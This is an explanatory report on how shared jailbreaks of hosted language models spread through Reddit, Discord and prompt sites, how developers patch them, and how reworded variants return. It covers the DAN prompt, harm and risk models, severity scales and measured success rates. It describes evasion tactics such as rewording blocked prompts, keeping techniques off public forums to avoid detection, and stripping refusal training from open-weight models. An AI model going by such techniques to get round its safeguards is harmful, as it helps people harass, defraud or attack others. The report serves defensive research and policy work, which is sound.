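# How shared AI jailbreaks lead to coordinated misuse, and how they are fixed and return

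## What a jailbreak is and what changes when it is shared

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to do something its developer meant to prevent. It gets past the model's safeguards, which are all the measures the developer uses against misuse. The models are mostly large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, which write text or computer code in response to a typed request, called a prompt. Because a jailbreak usually consists only of text, the person who finds one can post it for others to copy and paste. Coordinated misuse occurs when many people do harm with the same technique, whether they plan together or only copy one another. Developers respond by changing something so that the technique stops working (a fix, or patch), and users then look for a variant.

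### How developers protect a hosted model

Most people use these models over the internet. The model runs on its developer's computers, and every request and answer passes through systems the developer controls. The developer can therefore intervene at several points.

One safeguard is built into the model itself. After a model has learned to produce text, the developer trains it to refuse harmful requests, using feedback on its answers. This feedback comes from people in reinforcement learning from human feedback, and from another AI system in Constitutional AI. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), a paper on cheaper ways of monitoring models, describes such training as the first line of defence, but not one that can prevent all misuse. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, explains why. A model learns from examples which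 requests to answer and which to refuse, but what it learns is only an approximation, so it will misjudge some requests however good the examples are.

Classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model and usually smaller, that check incoming requests and outgoing answers and block those they judge harmful. They are now standard on the most capable models, so a forbidden request has to get past several systems instead of one. But many requests can serve good or bad ends. A company looking for weak points in its own software, for example, asks for much the same thing as a criminal who wants to break in. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block a band of requests that are probably harmless, a "safety margin", so that fewer dangerous ones slip through. Anthropic made this margin much wider for Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, than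 for any earlier launch. The drawback is over-blocking, the refusal of harmless requests.

Other safeguards work after the model has answered. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated tools that flag suspicious conversations and trained staff who then read them in context. The staff also consider the user's behaviour over time, because a message that looks harmless by itself can be part of a worrying pattern. Such review requires records. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company keeps customers' data from that model for 30 days to study jailbreaks, a policy customers dislike.

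When reviewers find a serious violation, the developer can act against the account. OpenAI disables it, may ban the same person's other accounts and tries to stop the person from opening new ones. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes an imaginary developer whose penalties escalate from a temporary suspension for repeated suspicious requests to a warning and then a ban, with reports to the police. Developers also vary what different accounts can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that refuses a broader range of requests from accounts the company rates as higher-risk.

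These layers protect some subjects better than others. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a conference talk about his team's work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Xander Davies reported that the team needed about five hours to jailbreak one model on requests about biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. He attributed the difference to companies deliberately investing in safeguards against a small set of dangers. Harassment and misinformation, the harms that crowds can most easily do, are probably outside that set, so the safeguards against them are probably among the weaker ones.

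### Narrow and universal jailbreaks, transfer, and open weights

A narrow jailbreak unblocks one or a few specific behaviours. A universal jailbreak is one reusable technique that unblocks a wide range of forbidden requests; Davies compares it to a recipe. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. Anthropic calls a technique universal if it unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours, even if they all fall within cybersecurity. Such a technique would rank halfway up CNAS's proposed scale, below one that also works in unrelated fields.

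In June 2026 researchers at Amazon found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that got the model to identify flaws in software. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow. It also found that several less capable models could identify the same flaws, so the capability gain, meaning what a jailbreak gives a user beyond the tools already available, would be close to zero. The US government still barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it withdrew the model from everyone until 1 July. Around the same time a hacker who goes by Pliny the Liberator published screenshots of Fable 5's answers on sensitive topics. An Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of the safety systems, because a true one would have to bypass the core safeguards. Counts of jailbreaks therefore depend on whose definition is used.

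A jailbreak transfers when a technique found on one model also works on another. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a scheme for scoring jailbreaks, counts the number of affected models and vendors toward severity. It separately scores how freely a user can redirect the technique to new subjects. Jailbreaks can transfer from weak models to strong ones. CyberScoop's September 2026 podcast episode *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* covers jailbreaks that began on small open-weight models and then worked on leading systems.

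An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and alter. Of the layers above, only refusal training comes with the files, and Davies points out that people who can edit the files can remove it. A private copy has no account to ban and sends no logs to the developer, who cannot fix copies that people have already downloaded. The cycle of fixes and new variants therefore applies to hosted models. Open-weight models still affect that cycle, because people can practise on them and use them after losing access elsewhere.

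### A historical example: "Do Anything Now"

The best-known shared jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which dates from ChatGPT's first months, in the winter of 2022–23. It was a role-play prompt that had ChatGPT answer as a character without rules. It was universal, since users could attach it to almost any request. IBM's *AI jailbreak* notes that most DAN prompts no longer work because developers keep updating their models.

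The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023) traces DAN to a 22-year-old college student named Walker, who had been reading a Reddit forum where users showed one another how to make ChatGPT speak in odd voices. He wrote his own prompt, which took about an hour and a half of testing according to Getahun's *Breaking ChatGPT* (2023), and posted it in December. The post rose to the top of the forum, and other users copied the prompt and built on it.

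Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. They suspected that OpenAI had blocked it, but the company declined to comment, so the fix is an inference from what users saw. They reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions with numbers. Vice reported that the fifth version, which went viral, appeared on 4 February 2023 and the sixth on 7 February. Soon afterwards, OpenAI seemed to have added more filters.

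Few of these people seem to have wanted to hurt anybody. Walker thought the restrictions also blocked content that should have been allowed. The person who wrote the fifth version told Getahun that it was "just a fun task", and partly a test of how popular the post would be compared with other DAN makers' posts. Users posted answers that ranged from silly to vile, but neither the Post nor Getahun reports a victim. DAN is good evidence of how fast people copy and rework a prompt, but it doesn't show how much harm follows.

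### What sharing changes

Finding a technique takes skill and time that copying a finished prompt does not. Davies gives a rough idea of the difference. His team broke one model in about ten minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed more than seven hours to break a model released six months later. The comparison is imperfect because the later model also had better safeguards, but someone else had already found the attack that took ten minutes.

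How much work a newcomer saves depends on what others have shared. CNAS grades how far a jailbreak has spread, from a single sophisticated team, to moderately capable groups that swap methods, to an openly published technique, and finally to an openly published prompt. Someone who reads about a technique must still write a working prompt from it, while anyone can paste a published prompt. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks also separates how easy a technique is to obtain from how much skill it takes to turn it into an attack. A well-known technique may have few users if it takes expertise and many attempts to work.

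Forums also rank the jailbreaks they collect. JailbreakChat, a 2023 website, let visitors vote on prompts, and *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses those votes to simulate two kinds of user. Novices choose a jailbreak with probability proportional to its net votes so far, while experienced users choose in proportion to how fast each one is currently gaining votes. Both rules are assumptions, not observed behavior. If they are roughly right, a fix aimed at the most famous prompt will stop novices but miss experienced users, who have already moved on to newer ones.

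Publicity also helps developers, who can read open forums too. Sean McGregor, founder of the Responsible AI Collaborative, told Getahun that jailbreakers were in effect helping OpenAI build its guardrails. On less open platforms, users have more time before developers discover their jailbreaks. In *PrompTrend* (2025), 42.9% of jailbreaks were first seen on Discord, a chat service whose groups admit members through invitation links. Defenders who watched only formal repositories saw the attacks after the communities had refined them. Open publication doesn't guarantee a quick fix, however. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) identified five prompts with an attack success rate of 95% on that year's ChatGPT models, meaning that the models answered 95% of the forbidden questions in the test. The oldest prompt had been online for more than 240 days.

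*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes a hypothetical developer that pays people who report jailbreaks and buys jailbreaks on black markets when the price falls below what a novice might conceivably spend. That threshold makes most sense if a jailbreak becomes much more dangerous once unskilled people can get it.

### Three forms of misuse

A skilled person can find a jailbreak and misuse it without telling anyone. If the developer notices, banning them may end the misuse, at least until they open another account.

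Many people can also copy the same technique without knowing one another or wanting the same thing, as DAN's users did. Banning one user leaves the prompt in circulation, so the developer needs to fix the model or its classifiers. But near-identical prompts from many accounts should be easier to spot than one person's private method.

An organised group divides the work. One member might find or buy the technique while others produce the material, choose the targets or do the posting. A fix disrupts such a group less than it disrupts a casual copier, because one member's job is to find the next technique. OpenAI has described this kind of division of labour in a cluster of accounts that worked mainly in Korean, many of them active in the same narrow time windows. Each account seemed to keep to one job, such as converting a browser extension or configuring a server. The cluster is an example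 of divided roles, but it is not evidence of a shared jailbreak. Developers try to link accounts to one another because each of these jobs looks like ordinary technical work on its own.

This report uses "coordinated misuse" to cover both independent copying and organised group work, although "coordinated" usually implies a plan. In both cases many people use the same technique, and a person harassed by a hundred strangers is no better off if the strangers have never met. Independent copying can also turn into group work, as when regulars on a forum start to take on tasks.

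### The life cycle of a technique

When a jailbreak goes through every stage, someone discovers a technique, uses it privately for a time and then shares it. The developer detects it and fixes it, for instance by retraining a classifier, and users then produce a variant. Re-emergence is the return of a fixed technique as a variant, in a later model or in another company's model. DAN went through most of these stages in about two months.

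Many techniques skip stages or go through them in a different order. Anthropic learned of the Amazon researchers' method through a report and trained a classifier that blocks it in over 99% of cases. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder reports a flaw privately and waits an agreed time before publishing it, so that the developer can fix it first. Some techniques are never permanently fixed. OpenAI tests new models, including GPT-6 Astra, against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods (*Safety overview*, 2026), which suggests that old techniques can come back.

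No single kind of evidence covers the whole cycle. Models of harm combine estimates, such as how many people would try a technique and how much it would help them, but contain no observations of actual harm. Researchers who study forums can see when prompts and their variants are shared, and count the votes and accounts involved, but they cannot see what a reader did after copying a prompt. Documented cases start with victims and with court or press records, and may not show which technique the offenders used or where they got it.

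Threat reports, in which companies describe misuse they have stopped, provide evidence about detection. They are based on logs that outsiders cannot read, and they leave out whatever the company missed or chose not to publish. Experiments can estimate the cost of finding a jailbreak and measure how much a jailbroken model helps its user, though the testers are not criminals and the tasks stop short of real harm. The best evidence about fixes and variants comes from repeat tests, in which researchers try an old technique, or a reworded version of it, on an updated model. Disclosure records show when a technique was reported and when it was fixed, but only for techniques that somebody reported. Private use is almost entirely hidden, because a person who finds a technique and tells nobody leaves traces only in the developer's own logs, and the developer has no logs of a downloaded open-weight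 model.

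## Estimating the harm from a shared technique

When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it has to decide how urgently to respond, usually before anyone knows how much harm the technique has done. A rough estimate needs three quantities:

harmful outputs = people misusing the technique × successful outputs per person per day × days until the fix

An output, such as an abusive message, a false news story or a piece of malicious code, counts as successful if the model produced it and the user could use it. Some of these would have existed without the jailbreak, because people could have written them by hand or got them from another model. Multiplying the total number of successful outputs by the share that people could not have produced otherwise gives the number that the jailbreak added.

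### How publicity changes the total

Some invented numbers show how the three quantities interact. Suppose that each user gets 2.5 successful outputs a day. A public post draws 2,000 users, and the developer blocks the technique after three days. A lone user and a closed group of 50 each go unnoticed for 180 days.

| Who has the technique | People | Days until the fix | Harmful outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
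| One person working alone | 1 | 180 | 450 |
| Readers of a public post | 2,000 | 3 | 15,000 |
| Members of a closed group | 50 | 180 | 22,500 |

The closed group has one-fortieth as many users as the public post but does 50% more harm, because its technique lasts 60 times as long. Publicity attracts users, but it can also shorten a technique's life by alerting the developer. With these lifetimes, the public post would do more harm only if it had more than 60 times as many users as the closed group.

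Small changes in these assumptions reverse the ranking. The public post overtakes the closed group if the fix takes longer than four and a half days, if the post draws more than 3,000 people, or if the developer discovers the group before day 120. A public prompt can also last much longer than three days. If 2,000 people had used the oldest prompt in Shen and colleagues' test every day for 240 days, they would have produced 1.2 million outputs.

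The formula assumes that everyone uses the technique at a constant rate from the first day to the last. Readers of a viral post probably don't. If they arrive evenly over the three days, the total halves to 7,500. If each gets one answer out of curiosity and then leaves, it falls to 2,000. Members of a closed group presumably joined for a purpose and may keep using the technique. A lone user could also match the public post's original total by automating requests, which would take about 84 successful outputs a day, or one every 17 minutes, for 180 days.

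The total also grows if the fix doesn't hold. A reworded variant that lasts another three days would bring the public post's total to 30,000 outputs, more than the closed group's. A partial fix might still let through one in ten of the outputs that used to succeed. If all 2,000 users kept trying, they would make 500 a day and match their total from before the fix in 30 days, though most casual users would probably give up sooner.

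Techniques can leak from closed groups too. Suppose someone leaks the group's technique, 2,000 people use it, and the developer fixes it three days later. The group makes 125 outputs a day, so a leak on day 30 gives a total of 18,750, which is less than the 22,500 the group would have made without the leak. A leak on day 120 gives 30,000. A leak reduces the total only if it happens before day 60. Reporting the technique privately to the developer is much better than leaking it. If a member did so on day 30 and the fix again took three days, the total would be 4,125.

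Counting outputs makes most sense when each one does its own damage, as an abusive message does. But building a weapon may take hundreds of answers, all of them useless unless the whole project succeeds, so how long somebody will keep trying matters more than the number of outputs.

### From red-team effort to a risk estimate

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* deals with this kind of harm. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) adopts this definition from a UK Ministry of Defence standard. A developer can argue that its model is unable to help with the harm, or that the model could help but safeguards keep the risk low. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* makes the second argument.

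The hypothetical developer is worried about novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spend more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm. Experts first write a set of requests that such a person would need answered. The developer then pays a red team, a group that attacks the safeguards, to get as many of these requests answered as possible. The developer records how long each member spends and grades every answer from 0 (no help) to 1 (as helpful as the same model without safeguards). The team should be at least as skilled and well equipped as the novices, and well paid for success, so that it takes less time than a novice would.

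The developer measures the effect of bans separately, since red-teamers who kept losing their accounts would spend less time looking for jailbreaks. When the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer tells them and adds a time penalty instead. To set the penalty, a separate team measures how long it takes to get round the identity checks on new accounts, and experts adjust the figure for illegal methods the team cannot try. The result is a curve showing how long it takes to evade the safeguards for any given number of requests.

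Turning that curve into a risk estimate takes several more numbers, mostly from surveys of experts. These are the number of attempts a year (*a*), the damage that a successful attempt does (*D*), the chance of success after spending time *t* on an attempt (*p*(*t*)), and the distribution of how long novices are willing to spend (*f*(*t*)). The expected damage per year is then

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

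The integral is the average chance of success across people who give up at different times. The developer works out R for a world with the safeguarded assistant and for a world without the assistant, and the difference is the risk that the assistant adds. (In the paper's printed equation for the world without the assistant, the success curve is the one for an assistant with no safeguards. This looks like a misprint.)

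Safeguards lower the risk by using up a novice's time, even if every answer can still be obtained. Suppose a novice with an unprotected model makes five useful requests a day and needs 100, which takes 20 days. If evading the safeguards adds 40 days, the novice reaches the same chance of success on day 60. If half of all novices would persist for 20 days but only a tenth would persist for 60, the safeguards stop four out of five of those who would otherwise have got that far.

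A shared universal jailbreak undoes this. Its discoverer may have spent the 40 days finding it, but people who copy it spend almost no time. According to the paper, those who find and share such a technique need not misuse the model themselves. Once novices have it, the risk rises toward that of an unprotected model.

The paper simulates this worst case. Novices start their attempts at random times, and at a chosen moment a universal jailbreak defeats the safeguards completely. Averaged over many runs, the risk rises to a higher plateau. In the published example it takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because people who have just gained access still have most of their work to do. The developer has promised to correct any dangerous deployment within one month. It retrains its model and classifiers on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours and can restrict access if that fails,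 so in the simulation it acts in time. The three-month figure comes from the example settings, not from data on real attackers.

Six assumptions underlie the model, and the paper concedes that some are false, though it argues that developers can choose cautious values to compensate:

- Novices succeed only if they spend at least two weeks on an attempt.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and the attempts are spread evenly over the year.
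- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices make the same requests, in the same order, whether or not there are safeguards.
- They aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Sharing a jailbreak conflicts with two of these assumptions. Attempts are not independent when one person's discovery saves everyone else the work. The number of attempts is also unlikely to stay fixed, because a famous jailbreak may tempt people who would never have tried otherwise. The simulation similarly assumes that the jailbreak's release does not change how often people make attempts. The correction is easy to calculate, since doubling the attempts doubles R, but a developer would need to know how much publicity increases attempts.

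The method also doesn't suit the harms that crowds can most easily cause. The paper acknowledges that its argument is hard to justify where a few requests can cause significant harm, or where the harm comes faster than the developer can respond. Both are true of harassment, since one message can hurt someone and a crowd can send thousands in an evening. The simple count of outputs suits harassment better, although it leaves out the reasons people give up.

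Some developers already do parts of this. In May 2025 Anthropic published a report on whether its safeguards were sufficient, including how well its rapid response to new jailbreaks worked. The company warned that the safeguards' effectiveness could change over time and promised to keep monitoring it. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* describes its calculation as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters" but still better than no model.

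### Rating a jailbreak's severity

A severity scale is cruder than a risk model but quicker to apply. When the US government and Anthropic disagreed in June 2026 about the jailbreak that led to Fable 5's suspension, they had no common scale. Software security has long used the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that jailbreaks need something similar, because nobody will ever fix them all and organisations have to decide which to deal with first.

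Anthropic published a draft of its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale when it restored Fable 5. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is supposed to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets, tasks or types of attack it works for.
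- Ease of weaponization is how little effort, and how little skill with language models, it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

The sum of the four scores sets a minimum level. Assessors can raise it, for instance if a fix will take a long time or the jailbreak is worse when combined with another, but they cannot lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, however many people know about it. Unreliable answers reduce the capability gain, because the attacker still needs expertise to pick out the good ones. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, while a jailbreak that yields only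 what common tutorials already teach is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software, disclosed in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found the flaw that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the jailbreak would have been severe. A jailbreak that gets a model to find it today is rated CJS-0, since every scanner already detects it. The model does the same thing in both cases, but other tools can now do it too. The Frontier Model Forum makes the same point about thresholds for extreme risk in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), noting that a capability that is advanced today may later become ordinary defensive practice. Ratings therefore go out of date, and a jailbreak can become less severe even if nobody fixes it.

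CNAS's proposal, which the US government would use to decide how to respond to an incident, also has four axes. Universality is the range of requests that the jailbreak unblocks. Depth is whether it works for a single exchange, a whole conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks is how dangerous the resulting content is, from content that is already available to content that enables severe harms otherwise out of reach, so it overlaps with Anthropic's capability gain. Diffusion is how many people can obtain or reproduce the technique.

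Unlike Anthropic, CNAS gives no scores and no rule for combining the axes. It wants officials to match the response to the overall risk. The mildest option is an ordinary patch. Stronger options are changing the safeguards more broadly, limiting access to users with verified identities, and withdrawing the model from the public. The government could also help likely targets strengthen their security, which would reduce the harm from each output even if the jailbreak kept working.

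Suppose a trusted researcher reports a technique to the developer in confidence, and a month later somebody posts it on a forum. On Anthropic's scale, discoverability rises from zero to its maximum. Ease of weaponization may also rise if the post contains a finished prompt, because readers have less work to do. The higher total may move the jailbreak to a higher level, unless its capability gain was zero, which keeps it at CJS-0. Under CNAS's proposal, diffusion rises from a single skilled team to an openly published technique, or one step further if the post includes the prompt. The other axes don't change, but the wider diffusion adds to the case for a faster and stronger response.

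Both scales rate how dangerous a jailbreak is while it works, not how much harm it will do over its lifetime, and neither accounts for the possibility that publicity will bring a fix sooner. For the same technique, both would therefore usually rank the public post above the closed group, even though the closed group does more total harm with the numbers in the table. Anthropic's scale accounts for time only by letting the assessor raise the level when no fix is near. Present danger is probably the right measure for a developer deciding what to fix today, but it is less useful for deciding how much effort to put into finding closed groups.

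CNAS's scale also suits closed groups better than Anthropic's does, because its diffusion axis has a step for them. Under Anthropic's draft, a technique that takes months of specialist work to find scores zero for discoverability, even if a group of 50 is already using it. An assessor who knew about the group could raise the final level, but the developer may not know the group exists.

0DIN's score is a weighted sum out of 10, in which the share of vendors affected counts for 25%, the share of models for 15%, the range of subjects for 30% and the fidelity of the answers for 30%. In 0DIN's worked example, a technique that affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, covers two of three subjects and has an average fidelity of 80% scores 6.95. The score doesn't include how many people have the technique. But the share of vendors affected helps to predict what happens after a fix,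 because users of a technique that works on several companies' models can switch to another company's model when one is fixed.

These proposals may converge. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a CVSS-style system that grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*).

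A shared scale would not settle who does the scoring. Gleave, whose nonprofit FAR.AI tests models for many developers, complains in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that developers listen to outside testers but dispute the severity of what they report. Capability gain leaves the most room for such disputes, because scoring it requires a comparison with everything else an attacker could use. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by saying that weaker models could find the same flaws. Under the company's own draft scale, that defence would bring a jailbreak's rating close to zero. The rule is reasonable, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in it, and somebody other than the developer should probably make the comparison.

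### Whether attackers have alternatives

The most serious objection to counting outputs is that many jailbreaks add very little harm if attackers can easily get the same help elsewhere. For many purposes, a search engine or a textbook is enough. Someone who wants a model that won't refuse can download an open-weight one and either remove its refusal training or jailbreak it. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (Chang, Conley and colleagues, 2025) ran automated attacks on eight open-weight models and found pervasive vulnerabilities in all of them. In FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026), low-skill attackers got past the safeguards of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro between 98% and 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and terrorism.

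The alternative can also be another company's hosted model. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions. It jailbroke Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for under $300 each, but did not jailbreak Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker who can do the job with any of the four has little reason to spend time on the two that resisted.

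If people could have got nine-tenths of their harmful outputs elsewhere, the public post in the table added 1,500 of them instead of 15,000. A fix would likewise prevent only 500 of the 5,000 harmful outputs the jailbreak allows each day, because users would get the rest from another source. On this view, developers who rush to fix well-known jailbreaks annoy ordinary users with over-blocking and barely improve safety.

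The harm a jailbreak adds depends on how much more capable the jailbroken model is than the best model the attacker can already use for the same task. An old open-weight model can write a cruel message about a classmate, so jailbreaking the newest hosted model adds little ability there. But the newest model may be the only one that can find a flaw in well-defended software. With its classifiers for Fable 5, Anthropic aims to block the discovery of flaws that other widely available models cannot easily find. It regards flaws that other models can find as low-risk, though its safety margin blocks many requests to find them too.

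The gap also changes over time. If an open-weight model catches up with the closed group's jailbroken model on day 90, only the first 90 days count, and the group has added 11,250 outputs instead of 22,500. The public post's three days came before day 90, so its 15,000 outputs all still count, and its total is now larger than the group's.

The share probably also differs between kinds of user. Many people who copy a viral prompt want something they could find elsewhere. A closed group that takes the trouble to keep a technique secret for six months probably needs the model it unlocks. If the share is 10% for the public post and 60% for the group, the totals are 1,500 and 13,500, a much wider difference than before.

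Some people who could have caused the same harm without the technique would not have done so. Running an open-weight model takes a suitable computer and some patience, while pasting a prompt into an app takes neither. A teenager who is angry with a classmate might paste the prompt but not set up the model. The share is larger if it includes everything that people *would not* have produced otherwise, and probably much larger for impulsive harms such as harassment. Anthropic's draft partly allows for this. According to Mitchell, a technique can count as severe if it substantially cuts the expertise, time or resources that a harmful task requires, even if the result is available elsewhere. The safety case goes further, since its assistant affects risk only through time.

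### Measuring the inputs

Errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four quantities (people, outputs, days and share) is wrong by a factor of three in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of 81. Independent errors would partly cancel, but the combined error would still typically be about ninefold. The table's estimate for the closed group is only 1.5 times its estimate for the public post, so figures this rough could not show which did more harm.

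Researchers can measure some inputs fairly well. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards on chemical weapons, for 54 models. In November 2026 it was 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. At those rates a user would need about 44 attempts a day on Gemini or 179 on GPT to get 2.5 successes, and so many failures could easily get an account banned. But these figures are averages over many attacks, and the technique that people choose to share is likely to work far more often. A rate for chemical weapons is also a poor guide to harassment, which developers guard against less carefully.

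Other inputs need comparisons or records that seldom exist. To estimate the share, somebody has to give people the same task with the jailbroken model, with the best alternative and with no AI. To measure a technique's lifetime, a developer needs to know when people started using it, but for a private technique it may know only when it noticed the use. In the safety case, red-team times can be measured, but experts have to estimate how many people would attempt mass harm and how much time they would spend on it. More precise red-teaming cannot correct errors in those estimates.

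The formula also cannot show how much sooner a technique stops working when it is publicized. The three days in the table are an assumption, and the result depends heavily on them. Measuring the effect of publicity would require data on when many techniques appeared, how widely they spread and when they stopped working. Even an accurate total would only count outputs, some of which would never reach a victim.

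The number of people misusing a public technique is especially hard to estimate. A post with 100,000 views might lead 20 people or 2,000 to use the technique, and some of them will be researchers, or the developer's staff checking whether it works.

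## Measurements of the people and forums that share jailbreaks

Researchers have counted the jailbreak prompts people post, the accounts that post them, the conversations people have with chatbots, and the survey respondents who say they have tried to get past a refusal, but nobody has counted the people who misuse a shared jailbreak. The existing counts describe the supply of jailbreaks fairly well and their use much less well.

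### A year of posted prompts

In the fullest count, Shen and colleagues collected prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023 in 14 places: three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites that collect prompts, and two existing datasets. They chose the Reddit forums by how many posts mentioned ChatGPT. For Discord, they searched a public directory, looked through the 20 largest matching servers, and kept those with a channel for collecting prompts. Of the 15,140 prompts they gathered, 1,405 (9.3%) were jailbreaks.

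The researchers relied mostly on users' own labels. They looked for tags such as "Jailbreak" and "Bypass", and treated everything on JailbreakChat and the forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak as a possible jailbreak. Three people then checked a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and almost always agreed on which were jailbreaks. A prompt could therefore enter the collection without ever having worked. Users often argued in the comments about whether a prompt worked.

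Of the 7,308 accounts that shared prompts of any kind, 803 shared at least one jailbreak, and 632 of those did so only once. Another 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, with an average of nine each. These 28 were 3.5% of the accounts that shared jailbreaks, but they posted about 250 jailbreaks, or nearly a fifth of the collection. The busiest account posted 36 on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models, including GPT-4 and Google's Bard. Accounts that posted only once supplied about 45% of the jailbreaks, so removing the 28 regular posters would have left most of the supply in place.

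The paper also reports 131 "jailbreak communities", which are clusters of similar prompts, not groups of people. The researchers scored every pair of prompts by how few edits would turn one into the other, linked the pairs that scored above a threshold, and used an algorithm to divide the resulting network into clusters. About 91% of the clusters held fewer than nine prompts. On average, two accounts shared the prompts in such a cluster in two places over 42 days. The 11 largest clusters each involved about 24 accounts and seven places, and lasted 208 days.

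Shen and colleagues suggest that large clusters grow because their prompts work, which encourages people to repost and modify them. Their tests support this only weakly, since prompts from the large clusters got 68.5% of forbidden questions answered, compared with 64.4% for a sample from the smaller ones. Chance, timing and a memorable name probably explain much of the difference in popularity.

Prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites 23 days later on average. One cluster that began on Discord took 109 days to reach the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. The researchers found Discord comments in which users asked others not to repost the prompts publicly, to avoid detection. This is a rare measurement of how long a loosely closed group can keep a technique to itself. These delays are somewhat shorter than the 180 days assumed for the closed group in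 the previous section, but of the same order of magnitude.

From September 2023 the websites became the main source, supplying more than three-quarters of each month's jailbreaks. The largest, FlowGPT, accounted for 405 of the year's 1,405. According to Shen and colleagues, users had begun to package a jailbreak with a model and offer the two as a service on these sites, while Reddit and Discord served more to advertise these services. Visitors can use such a service without copying a prompt.

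Jailbreaks can appear in this collection later than they were first shared. Its earliest version of DAN is from 8 January 2023, although Walker had posted his prompt on Reddit in December. Since the researchers missed the start of a jailbreak as famous as DAN by a week or more, they probably missed the start of many obscure ones by longer.

### Whether the posted prompts worked

To test the prompts, Shen and colleagues took five from each of the 11 largest clusters. They used GPT-4 to generate 390 questions that OpenAI's rules forbade its models to answer, 30 in each of 13 areas, and tested every question on each model five times with each prompt. The success rate of 68.5% is for GPT-3.5, the model most of the prompts targeted. That figure overstates the effect of the jailbreaks, because GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the same questions without one. In political lobbying, it answered 97% without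 a jailbreak and 90% with one, because some of the prompts caused it to refuse. Jailbreaks made the most difference in areas where the model had been refusing, raising the share of answered questions from 1% to 63% for fraud and from 13% to 59% for hate speech.

The oldest of the five prompts with a 95% success rate had been online for 240 days. That is how long people could find it, not how long it worked, because the researchers ran the main test on versions of the models frozen in March 2023. They then repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5.

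| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Large clusters, average | Large clusters, best prompt | Smaller clusters, average | Smaller clusters, best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 64.4% | 100% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% | 61.4% | 100% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% | 16.2% | 86.7% |

The well-known prompts worked almost as well in June as in March, but most of them failed in November. OpenAI did not announce a fix, but the researchers found that the November model refused even to add one and one when a blocked prompt was attached. The model had apparently learned to recognise the prompts, but was as likely as before to answer the questions on their own.

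Rewording a prompt can get around such a fix. Reworded versions raised the best prompt's success rate from 47.7% to as much as 85.7%, and users would typically need fewer than ten attempts to beat the original rate. Three prompts from the smaller clusters, two from Discord and one from FlowGPT, also still had success rates above 80% after the update. The famous prompts lost more of their effectiveness than the obscure ones, as one would expect if publicity helps developers find jailbreaks, but the difference is modest and OpenAI has not said how it chose what to block.

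### A smaller count from 2025

*PrompTrend* covers January to May 2025, after developers had had two more years to improve their safeguards. Its software monitored Reddit, Discord, X, security forums and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The researchers filtered for posts that used any of 127 security-related terms, then used a language model to assess which of those described a real weakness. This left 352 candidates, which they reduced to 198 distinct prompts by discarding unreadable files and near-duplicates.

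| Where the prompts came from | Shen and colleagues, 2023 | *PrompTrend*, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Discord | 469 (33.4%) | 85 (42.9%) |
| Reddit | 425 (30.2%) | 62 (31.3%) |
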